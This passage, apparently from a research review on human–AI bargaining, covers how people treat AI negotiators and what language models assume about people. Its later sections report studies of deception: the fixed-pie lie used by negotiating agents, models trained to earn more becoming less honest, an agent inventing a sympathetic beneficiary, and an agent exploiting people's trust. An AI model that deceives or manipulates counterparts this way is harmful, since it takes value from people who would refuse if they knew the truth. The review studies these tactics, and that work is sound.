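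The weight when behind was −0.07 with a human counterpart and between −0.12 and 0.04 with the machines, so people disliked being behind a machine about as much as being behind a person. This supports using the same α for people and machines. But all these values are close to zero, and von Schenk and colleagues estimated reactions to kindness separately, so the agent should take the value of α from bargaining data.

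A kind move raised the weight people put on a human counterpart's payoff by 0.13. The increase was similar for machines that earned money for a person, and disappeared for machines that didn't. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, people also responded much less when dice, rather than a person, chose the first move. An agent's generous first move is therefore likely to prompt some gratitude if people know whom the agent earns money for, but may prompt none otherwise. The experiment with machines is less informative about retaliation, because it found no sign that unkind moves made people harsher even towards other people.

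People who were not told who received the AI's earnings behaved as if no person did. Afterwards, 41.9% said they had believed that nobody got the money. In a separate group who read the same instructions but didn't play, only 18.2% said this. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that players believed what made it easier to be selfish. Customers might react the same way to a shop's sales agent that doesn't say who profits, even though the shop obviously does. The agent could correct this by saying whom it acts for, or exploit it by inventing a sympathetic beneficiary.

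Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its gains, and whether or not the researchers explained the algorithm to them. But participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

### Why the results on refusals conflict

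The evidence that people offer machines less is fairly consistent, but the evidence on refusals is mixed. The largest experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2025), had 2,905 people in its main part. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a real participant, who received the resulting payoff. In an ultimatum game over 10 points, people offered 4.81 when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. The smallest offer they would accept was 4.12 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT.

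In contrast, *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found that people accepted a low offer more often when they thought it came from an AI. In the study, 626 people each received an offer of 10 cents in a single ultimatum game over $1. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person.

Fu and colleagues describe two further studies. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated ultimatum game and found that when offers came from an AI, people refused unfavourable ones more often and favourable ones less often. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders preferred a human opponent even if it cost them money.

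| Study | Person's role | Game | Does a person receive the AI's earnings? | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Proposer | Three stages | No | Offers 41.7% | Offers 38.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | Proposer | Three stages | Possibly, a bystander | Offers 41.7% | Offers 38.3% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Proposer | Ultimatum | Yes, the person it decides for | Offers 48.1% | Offers 45.3% |
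| Fu and colleagues | Responder | Three stages | No | Accepts 85.3% of unequal offers | Accepts 86.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Responder | Three stages | Possibly, a bystander | Accepts 85.3% of unequal offers | Accepts 97.6% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Responder | Ultimatum | Yes, the person it decides for | Threshold 41.2% | Threshold 41.7% |
| *Lay belief about AI* | Responder | Ultimatum, 10% offer | Not specified | Accepts 37.5% | Accepts 49.2% |

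Some of the conflict matters little in practice. Dvorak and colleagues found that thresholds rose by only half a percentage point of the money, which is practically no difference for an agent choosing an offer. They could detect such a small rise because so many people took part and each person stated one threshold for a human and another for ChatGPT.

The size of the offer may explain why people accepted 10 cents more often from software. An offer of 40% gives people little to resent, so it matters less who made it. A 10% offer looks like an insult from a person but may feel less like one from software, much as people in Blount's experiment accepted lower offers from a random device. *Lay belief about AI* proposes a different explanation, that people see AI as more rational and so become more calculating themselves. But the researchers measured this belief after participants had decided,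 so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.

Even with the higher acceptance rate, 10 cents isn't a good offer. If people accept it 49.2% of the time, an AI that keeps the other 90 cents earns about 44 cents on average. It would earn 50 cents from an even split if people always accepted.

Repeated play could explain why Borthakur and colleagues found more refusals of unfavourable offers. Someone who expects to meet the same AI again may turn down an offer so that the AI learns to offer more. People have no such motive in a single game, and it made no sense against GPT-5.4 in Osaka.

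When an AI earned money for a person, acceptance rose sharply in Osaka but not in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. This conflict is the hardest to resolve, but the difference may lie in who that person was. In Osaka, it was a bystander who had not sent the AI to bargain and might lose money through no fault of their own. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, it was the other player, who in some cases had chosen to let ChatGPT decide. Responders might have held those players responsible for its offers. The principal of a real agent is usually like those players, since they chose to use the agent and told it what to pursue. An agent should therefore not expect the 12-point rise in acceptance just because its principal is human.

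Having a bystander receive the AI's points made dictators more generous in von Schenk and colleagues' games, but it did not make proposers more generous in Osaka. A dictator's decision cannot be refused, so caring more about the recipient can directly change how much the dictator gives. Proposers in Osaka had to consider refusals whoever received the AI's points, and this may have mattered more than any concern for the bystander.

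Erlei and colleagues' finding also suggests that an agent could overestimate how willing people in general are to accept its offers. If people who dislike dealing with AI go elsewhere, the agent's records will contain only those who stayed.

### Guilt and trust

People may give a machine less because they feel no guilt about it, or because they expect it to treat them badly. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch emphasised the first explanation in their 2016 paper *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. Von Schenk and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation, since people disliked being behind a machine but didn't mind being ahead of one that earned nothing for anyone.

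In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to separate guilt from mistrust, using four standard games and a new one about reciprocity. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but were less willing to cooperate with them in return. Mistrust can't explain this, because people who expected cooperation took advantage of it.

This reaction may depend on culture. In a 2025 study, people in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. People in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Yet the participants in Osaka offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered one another. Bargaining may differ from the cooperation games in the 2025 study, so an agent in Japan shouldn't assume that being labeled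 an AI makes no difference.

Mistrust does matter in other experiments. Dvorak and colleagues found that 74% of people trusted a human partner in a trust game, but only 62% trusted ChatGPT. In a prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated with a person and 49% with ChatGPT. In a coordination game, where both players gain by making the same choice, 69% chose the most common option with a person and 60% with ChatGPT. Lack of guilt cannot explain the drop in the coordination game, because nobody gains from failing to coordinate. People seem to have been less sure what ChatGPT would do.

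Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023), in *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, tested whether a person's presence increases trust in an algorithm. Their 101 participants played repeated trust games against the same program. They granted trust 43% of the time when they thought it was a person and 23% when they knew it was an algorithm. When they had met its programmer on a video call and the programmer stayed online, they granted trust 30% of the time, which was not clearly different from either of the other rates. The points had no cash value, so these figures are a poor guide to how much trust would fall with money at stake.

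An agent's behaviour can also change how people respond to it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* cites studies in which the difference in how people treated human and AI partners shrank or disappeared when the agents acted fairly or the players shared norms of cooperation. An agent that deals with the same person repeatedly should therefore give more weight to how that person has responded and less to the average effect of being known as an AI.

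### What people think an agent may do

People may also judge an agent by different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked participants to rate how socially appropriate various choices would be if a person or a language model made them, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

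In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. They considered an even split the most appropriate, whoever made it. But they rated every division that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. The gap was 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for an even split. So people seem to object partly to a machine making the decision, not only to selfish divisions.

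In the second study, 1,505 people in the United States rated refusals in an ultimatum game. They judged refusing an offer on someone's behalf to be about as appropriate for a language model as for a person. So turning down a poor offer for a principal is unlikely to break a norm just because the agent is a machine.

People also rated refusing a low offer from a language model about as appropriate as refusing one from a person. When the responder would get 6 or more out of 10, they rated refusing a language model as more appropriate than refusing a person, by 0.12 to 0.17. But Borthakur and colleagues found that people actually refused favourable offers from an AI less often. An agent can use ratings of appropriateness to avoid causing offence, but not as a substitute for acceptance rates.

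### What to change in the counterpart model

An agent should make these changes only when people know they are dealing with an AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, when participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. If an agent has to disclose that it is an AI, a model fitted to pairs of people needs adjusting.

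The table gives rough starting values.

| Part of the model | People know that the AI earns for a person | Nobody benefits, or the AI doesn't say who does |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other side when ahead (β) | Reduce by about 30% | Set close to zero |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | Keep | Keep |
| Gratitude for a kind move | Keep | Set close to zero |
| Offers expected from people | Reduce by 6–8% | Reduce by about 8% |
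| Chance that people trust the agent | Reduce by about 12 percentage points | Reduce by at least as much |
| Chance that people accept a given offer | Keep, but allow for 10 points either way | Keep, but allow for 10 points either way |

The changes to β and gratitude come from one US experiment, and the reduction in trust comes mainly from Dvorak and colleagues. The last row is a judgement about conflicting results, and acceptance of very low offers could well rise. If people can choose between the agent and a human partner, the group experiment suggests reducing expected offers by nearly 30% instead of 6–8%.

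None of these experiments estimated θ, the sensitivity to guilt. Until someone does, an agent could reduce θ in proportion to β, assuming that people who care less about the other side's payoff also care less about disappointing it.

The evidence doesn't yet justify raising precision on the assumption that people reason more carefully with a machine. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that a theoretical threshold for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma predicted people's behaviour better when they faced a profit-maximising AI. People may have made fewer errors, but they may instead have cared less about their opponent or expected it to behave as the theory assumes.

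These changes have little effect on the best offer in an ultimatum game, because the acceptance threshold depends on α. They matter much more when an agent asks for a favour. In the Colored Trails experiment, responders needed a β above 0.44 to grant the favour described earlier. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and would grant it. Reducing their β by 30% gives 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the model predicts that nobody would. Real values of β vary more smoothly, and some people would surely still help. But all four people who granted such favours in that experiment thought they were helping another person.

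## What language-model agents assume about people

The agents that Gal and colleagues built for Colored Trails predicted responses with a formula that anyone could inspect. Most current agents are general language models with no such formula. A user can learn what such an agent assumes about people by asking it for predictions or by inferring its assumptions from its offers. An agent that offers 5% of the money seems to expect people to accept almost anything. An offer of 50%, whether from an agent or a person, could reflect either caution or generosity.

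### Offers in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig gave six language models a hypothetical ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the opponent as either a person or an AI. The third column below is an approximation based on their regression results.

| Model | Average offer, all conditions | Average offer when advising a person who faces a person | Smallest share it would accept, on average |
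|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 3% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 48% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 18% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 62% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 63% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the offers. Some were close to the selfish equilibrium prediction, some were close to the 40–50% that people usually offer, and some were well over half. The same model could show more than one pattern. For example, Llama 3.3 offered over 90% when it played for itself against another AI, but far less when it advised a person.

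Four of the models offered a smaller share as the amount of money rose, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma offered a larger share. Most models offered more to people than to AIs, by as much as 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, but Gemma offered people 24 points less than it offered AIs.

The models also explained their offers. GPT-5 mini once wrote that a rational responder would accept anything above zero, so offering 1% was best. Mistral advised one user to keep $1 out of $10 and give an AI opponent $9, to make acceptance more likely. Many of the generous offers came with similar reasoning about avoiding a refusal. Some explanations contained errors, such as calling the game zero-sum. Araujo and Uhlig caution that an explanation doesn't show how a model arrived at its offer. They suspect the generosity comes from training models to be helpful, but did not test this. They also prompted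 the models for an amount to propose without stating that the proposer wanted as much money as possible.

To estimate how much proposers lose by making these offers, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people accept 25% or more and refuse anything less. A proposer can then keep at most 75%, so an even split gives up a third of the achievable payoff. When the models advised a person playing against another person, DeepSeek's offers gave up 31% of that payoff, Mistral's 58%, GPT-5 mini's 92% and Gemma's 100%. GPT-5 mini and Gemma did badly because they offered too little, while Mistral usually offered too much.

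The 25% assumption makes even splits look worse than they are. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, a proposer who offers a quarter earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.50 for an even split and about 0.29 for an offer of 4%. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models were not trying to maximise the proposer's payoff. GPT-5 mini may well have been trying to, but with a wrong assumption about which offers people accept.

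Newer models have superseded all six, five of which were small enough to run on a laptop. The results don't hold even for closely related models. For example, GPT-5.4 nearly always opened with 40 points out of 100 in the Osaka experiment.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Asking a model to predict people's choices avoids having to guess the model's aims. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with 9,831 choices between gambles. It compares both people's choices and the models' predictions with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payout.

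People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions correlated less with both the rule and people's choices. More capable models tended to expect people to be more rational. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers closer to human behaviour than its predictions for humans were.

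People make a similar mistake. In a second task, GPT-4o and human participants inferred what someone liked from that person's choices, and their inferences correlated at 0.97. Both treated the choices as more rational than they probably were. A model can therefore seem to understand people because it interprets them as other people do, but still predict their behaviour badly.

These choices were between gambles that affected nobody else's payoff, so the study didn't test whether the models expected people to be selfish. The models are also old. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) found that later ones don't treat people as perfectly rational. Kim used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player, who expects the others to choose at random, guesses 33. A level-2 player guesses 22, and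 in equilibrium everyone guesses 0.

Of the 28 models Kim tested, 21 guessed clearly lower when told their opponents were AIs. Their median guess was 20 against people and zero against other AIs. A guess of 20 is sensible if people's guesses average about 30. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but the result requires only that the models expect people to reason fewer steps than AIs. The game is also famous, so the models may have recalled how people usually play it.

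### Knowing, predicting and acting

A model may have learned from its training data that people often refuse low offers. Predicting whether a particular seller will refuse $3 is a different ability, and so is choosing a good offer based on that prediction. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that roughly correspond to these three abilities.

The knowledge test used multiple-choice questions from an international economics contest. In the prediction test, the models predicted a person's next move in a game from their play in earlier rounds, or their first move in a new game from their play in other games. In the action test, the models played Kim's two-thirds game against recorded human choices.

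| Model | Economics questions correct | Average error, next move (out of 100) | Average error, new game (out of 100) | Games won against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 19.4 | 26.7 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 22.0 | 25.5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 21.1 | 26.1 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 18.1 | 27.1 | 17% |

GPT-5.4 answered far more economics questions correctly than the older GPT-4.1, but it predicted people's next moves less accurately and won half as often. The questions cover economics in general, so they only roughly measure what a model knows about fairness. The win rates help compare the models but don't show whether any of them played well, since a typical player in a group of ten wins only about a tenth of the time.

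An average error of about 25 points is large for an agent that has to choose between offering 30% and 40%. The error matters most when the agent has seen how someone behaves elsewhere but has never bargained with them. Blanco and colleagues documented that people behave inconsistently from one game to another, which probably accounts for some of this error.

The general-purpose models also made people look too much alike. Among the highest-ranked of them, predictions varied only 53–70% as much as people's actual responses, compared with 93% for Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. These figures are averages over nine tasks, including personality surveys, but the same mistake would affect how much an agent offers someone. Suppose the smallest share people will accept follows a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An agent that thinks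 the standard deviation is 5.3 points would offer about 39% and expect 4% of people to refuse, when about one in six would. The best offer is 43.5%, but the mistake lowers the agent's average earnings only from about 51% of the money to 50%.

Changing a model's settings can restore some of this variety, but Teo found that it does not reproduce the reasoning behind the variety. The models in that study also did not update their beliefs about other players during a game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews fifteen direct comparisons, reports that language models are generally either fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to Nash equilibrium. An agent that expected people to behave as it does could therefore be too optimistic in one game and too cynical in another, and it can't correct for this by assuming that its bias always runs in the same direction.

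### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with accurate information about their counterparts. Two copies of a language model, Qwen3-235B, negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including the price, warranty and delivery date, and some terms mattered more to each side than others. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

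An informed seller should be able to give way on things the buyer cares about and ask for a higher price in return. The table shows each side's results on a scale from 0, the worst deal it could accept, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who was informed | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
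| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller's result fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The agents' written reasoning showed that they had identified the other side's priorities, as expected when the prompt listed them. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

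Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both agents were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same gap between inference and strategy. The experiment shows that an agent can model its counterpart accurately and still fail to use that model to negotiate better. Because neither model negotiated with people and neither side's payoff formula included any concern for fairness, the experiment did not test how an agent would use a model of someone's sense of fairness.

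### How agents make concessions

An agent with a good model of its counterpart should also bargain differently when the other side is desperate or has better options. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared records of people negotiating a house sale with negotiations in which each of four small OpenAI models played both buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between these limits. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, so the buyer got most of the gain.

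Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total distance the negotiator is willing to move, a is the pace and c sets the timing. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends because tanh levels off near −1 and 1. From the curve, the researchers calculated the proportion of the negotiation that fell outside the steep part. A score near 1 means the negotiator held firm, conceded in a short burst and then held firm again, while a score near 0 means steady concessions throughout.

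When negotiating in ordinary language, human buyers scored 0.64 and model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. Model sellers scored between 0.56 and 0.74, much closer to the human sellers' 0.72.

In further tests, Shah and colleagues gave one or both sides better alternatives and more time, or worse alternatives and less time. When the prompt described the house, GPT-4.1 nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o mini's was $225,000 in all six scenarios. The models seemed to ignore bargaining power. But the prompts gave the buyer a target of $225,000, so some of the low prices may have come from buyers following instructions rather than misjudging the seller.

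### Similar totals from different conduct

An agent's overall results may not show how it treats its counterpart. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, so trades could benefit both sides. They then ran the same games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which revised their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal.

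The table shows results for the version with three colours.

| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Average chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals, but GPT-4o proposers kept much less for themselves. They were instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a losing trade, yet some of their proposals would have lost them money. This generosity didn't reduce the group's total, because another copy of GPT-4o received whatever the proposer gave away. Against people, the same generosity could have left GPT-4o's principal with a poor deal.

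People often offered one chip for one chip, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a sign of fairness. But trading equal numbers of chips doesn't mean equal gains when players value the colours differently, and one-for-one trades are also easy to work out. When people described their strategies, they mentioned profit about twice as often as cooperation.

The Bayesian agents assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off. Their opponents were copies of themselves and did accept such trades, so the test was easy for the selfish model. The equilibrium agent in Colored Trails made a similar assumption, and people refused many of its offers. Qian and colleagues' results therefore don't show which agent would do best with people. Both language models also date from 2024. Two newer but smaller ones, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly proposed one-for-one chip swaps and earned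 less.

For the bicycle sale, a designer could find out where an agent goes wrong by testing its predictions separately from its offers. The agent would estimate the probability that the seller accepts each price, and the designer would compare these estimates with records of similar sales. An ordinary program would then use the formula for V(x) to find the best offer. If the estimates are accurate but the agent's own offers are much worse than the program's, giving the agent more information about sellers is unlikely to help, and the program should choose the price.

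## How predictable fairness can be exploited

Exploitation here means using a prediction of someone's fairness, trust or guilt to obtain terms they would refuse if they understood how the agent had chosen them. An agent can also use such a prediction to accommodate someone's sense of fairness. Suppose it expects a bicycle seller to refuse anything less than $4 of the $10 gain, so it offers $4 instead of five cents. The seller would probably not mind learning how the agent chose the price.

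Researchers could measure this by offering two similar groups the same terms and telling only one group how the agent chose those terms, including what it had predicted, what else it could have offered and who would get the money. If 80% of the uninformed group accepted but only 50% of the informed group did, the agent would be exploiting at least 30% of the people it dealt with.

This test misses some ways of taking advantage of people. Someone who has to sell a bicycle today to pay the rent might accept five cents even after a full explanation. A deal can also fail the test when there is little to object to, because some people would refuse a generous offer just to avoid dealing with software that had analysed them. Exploited people may still be better off than with no deal. For example, a seller can gain $1 from a sale they would have refused if they had known more.

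### Does a better model of fairness leave people worse off?

There is a simple argument that predictable fairness can be exploited. The more accurately an agent predicts what people will accept, the more it can earn for its principal, and all of that gain comes from the counterpart. Principals want as much as they can get, and counterparts can't protect themselves because they don't see what the agent is doing.

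The claim about earnings is mostly right. In the 2004 Colored Trails experiment, the agent with a model of people's social preferences earned 37% more than the one that played the equilibrium. But an agent can also fail to benefit from what it knows about people. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model sell a car, and telling it what the buyer cared about did not improve its results.

An agent that expects everyone to be selfish offers almost nothing, and most people refuse, so both sides miss out. An agent that predicts people better can therefore leave both the principal and the counterpart better off. The table shows the average division of the money as the agent learns more, using the four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999.

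| What the agent knows | Agent's share | People's share | Lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes people are selfish and offers almost nothing | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| How common each type is, so it offers everyone a third | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Each person's type, but with 36% of its guesses wrong | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Each person's exact acceptance threshold | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

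An agent that learns how common each type is doubles its own share and raises people's share from 0 to 0.30. If the agent can tell people apart, it can offer each person exactly their threshold, α/(1 + 2α). Nobody refuses, so no money is wasted, but people get about a quarter less than when everyone received the same offer.

The loss falls on the people who demand least.

| α | Proportion of people | Share received when everyone is offered a third | Share received from a personal offer |
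|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 (they refuse) | 0.44 |

An agent that can't tell selfish people from fair-minded ones has to offer both a third of the money. The selfish people are protected by the fair-minded people's readiness to refuse, until the agent can tailor its offer to each person. People with an α of 4 receive more money from these personal offers but are no happier, because at the smallest offer they would accept, their dislike of being behind exactly cancels the value of the money. Under Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, personal offers reduce people's average utility from 0.15 to zero.

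Imperfect personalisation can reduce the total even further. In the third row of the first table, half of the agent's guesses about people's types are well-founded and correct. The other half are random draws from the distribution, and the agent can't tell which are which. It earns the most by offering almost nothing to people it thinks are selfish, 4/9 to those it thinks have an α of 4, and a third to everyone else. Compared with offering everyone a third, this earns the agent only 0.03 more, costs people 0.07, and wastes more of the money.

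Personalized offers could also hurt poorer people most. In the Slovak experiment described earlier, people refused low offers less often when the sum was large relative to local wages. If poorer people likewise refuse less often because the same sum is larger relative to their income, an agent that estimated individual thresholds would offer them the least.

Researchers are working on personalisation. Keskin and colleagues describe tests of whether language models can infer an opponent's preferences from past offers. They also describe research on how robot shop clerks learn sales strategies for a particular venue. But one person's sense of fairness is hard to predict. In BehaviorBench, leading models' predictions of people's first move in a new game were off by about 25 points out of 100 on average. The agent's knowledge of a stranger is likely to be closer to the second row of the table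 than to the last.

Fehr and Schmidt's model shows how much personal offers take from people, but it can't show whether this is exploitation. People in the model care only about who gets what, so learning how the agent chose an offer would never change whether they accept it. Real people also care about what else the other side could have offered. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, participants refused an 8-2 split most often when the proposer could have chosen an even one. If a seller learned that the agent had offered 4/9 to a more stubborn stranger, they would know that it could have offered them more too, and they might well refuse.

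### Refusing protects people and trusting exposes them

A person who is ready to refuse an unequal offer can make the agent lose a deal, so an agent that knows this offers more. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* simulated people who adapt over time and found that adding AI responders did more to promote fairness than adding AI proposers. When success had only a weak influence on which strategies spread, a single AI responder was enough to make both simulated human proposers and responders fully fair. In a harder case, it took at least 58 AI responders, and AI proposers alone had no effect.

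An agent has no such reason to offer more to people who are trusting, guilt-prone or generous. A trusting investor has already handed over the money when the trustee decides how much to return. People with a high β will give something up when they are ahead, and people with a high θ (sensitivity to guilt) will pay to avoid disappointing someone. So an agent that wants only money will offer more to someone it thinks has a high α, but ask more of someone it thinks has a high β or θ.

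Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between α and β, so some people may be generous when they are ahead but not quick to refuse when they are behind, and an agent could take a lot from them.

Even a high α protects someone only if they know how unequal the deal is. In Straub and Murnighan's study, many more people would accept one cent when they didn't know the size of the sum being divided. An agent can have a similar effect by lying about what it wants.

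### Making a lopsided deal look equal

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) explain this kind of lie with an example in which a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, the fairest deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets fruit they value at $20.

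Suppose she says she likes all the fruit equally. He now thinks any deal with three pieces each is fair, so he agrees to take the oranges and let her have the apples. He believes they each got $15, but she got $30. If he knew this and had an α above 1, he would rather neither of them got anything. As with personal offers, the total is larger than in the fair deal ($45 instead of $40), but the other person gets less.

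In the misrepresentation game defined by Gratch and colleagues, a player tries to learn what the other side wants without revealing their own preferences, then looks for the false preferences that would earn them the most from a deal the other side still considers fair and efficient. The analysis assumes that people want equal gains and are honest about their preferences if the other side seems honest. It also assumes that people tend to think the other side wants the same things they do, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias.

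If a liar already knows the other side's preferences, and both sides only rank the items, the most profitable lie is to claim the same ranking as the other side. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie. They compared it with honesty for all 14,400 possible pairs of rankings of five items, and the lie never earned less. When the items could be divided freely, the lie always left the other side with 7.5 of a possible 15 points. But in simulations where the liar had to learn the other side's preferences by asking questions and answering in return, honesty sometimes earned more.

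Gratch and colleagues recruited 75 people online to test whether people would fall for the lie. Each read a conversation about dividing fruit, imagined taking part, and judged the final offer. The offer was the same in every version, but the versions differed in what the other side revealed about its preferences.

| What the other side revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (out of 5) | Trust rating (out of 5) |
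|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences that matched the participant's | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Its real preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

This comes close to the test for exploitation, because the first two groups judged the same offer and only one knew what the other side really wanted. The difference of 30 percentage points suggests that about a third of those who accepted after the lie would have refused if they had known the truth. With about 26 people in each group, the real difference could be from under 10 points to over 50. Participants also had no money at stake. Trust ratings hardly differed, so there was no sign that the lie made people suspicious. Gratch's explanation is that "people tend to believe we're fighting over the same things" (quoted in Good, 2016, *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*).

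Nazari and Gratch (2016), in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, found that people also told this lie in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations. When the two sides wanted different things, so that a good trade could benefit both, 88% of lies took this form. Liars earned significantly more than honest negotiators in these cases, and their opponents rated them as no less honest.

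Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, then had computer agents use the lie in live negotiations with people. The lying agent won more points than an honest one and still seemed fair and honest. In a second study, they tested how far such agents could push for more. The agents gained a lot in the short term but left people dissatisfied, so the researchers doubted that the approach would succeed for long.

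Repeated dealings seem to make the lie easier to notice. In *Effect of Misrepresentation over Human-Agent Repeated Negotiations* (Yoshioka and Fujita, 2021), people negotiated three times in a row with the same agent. Some agents always lied, some lied in one or two of the negotiations, and one was always honest. The lying agents earned slightly more on average than the honest one, but the difference was not statistically significant. People were less suspicious of the honest agent than of any other. They became suspicious when an agent's choices didn't match its stated preferences, for example when it refused an equal split of the item it claimed to want most.

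These results don't clearly favor honesty. Yoshioka and Fujita don't report how many people took part, so the study may have been too small to detect a real gain from lying. People also earned slightly more on average against the lying agents than against the honest one, though this difference could also be due to chance. So the people who noticed the lies didn't necessarily earn less because of them.

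An agent may learn to deceive without being designed to. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes language models that bargained with one another over text, each with only part of the relevant information. Under several training set-ups, training models to earn more made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When buyers and sellers trained together, sellers came out ahead, the total gain fell below that of untrained models, and the two sides did not reach a cooperative compromise. No people took part, so the study does not show how often the lies would fool a person.

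People disagree about whether it is wrong to lie about what one wants in a negotiation. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association's code forbids lawyers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but doesn't count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, because people expect some exaggeration. Others object that such lies harm the other side even when they are legal. Under the definition used here, the lie exploits people who would refuse the deal if they knew the truth, even where such lies are customary. An experienced negotiator who expects the exaggeration and would accept the deal anyway is not exploited.

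### An agent trained to win people's trust

The fruit example depends on a false statement, but the agent in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) could take advantage of people's trust without saying anything. It played a ten-round trust game with people. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any number of them to the agent, which received three times that amount. The agent then returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of what it had received. Each unit was worth one cent to the person.

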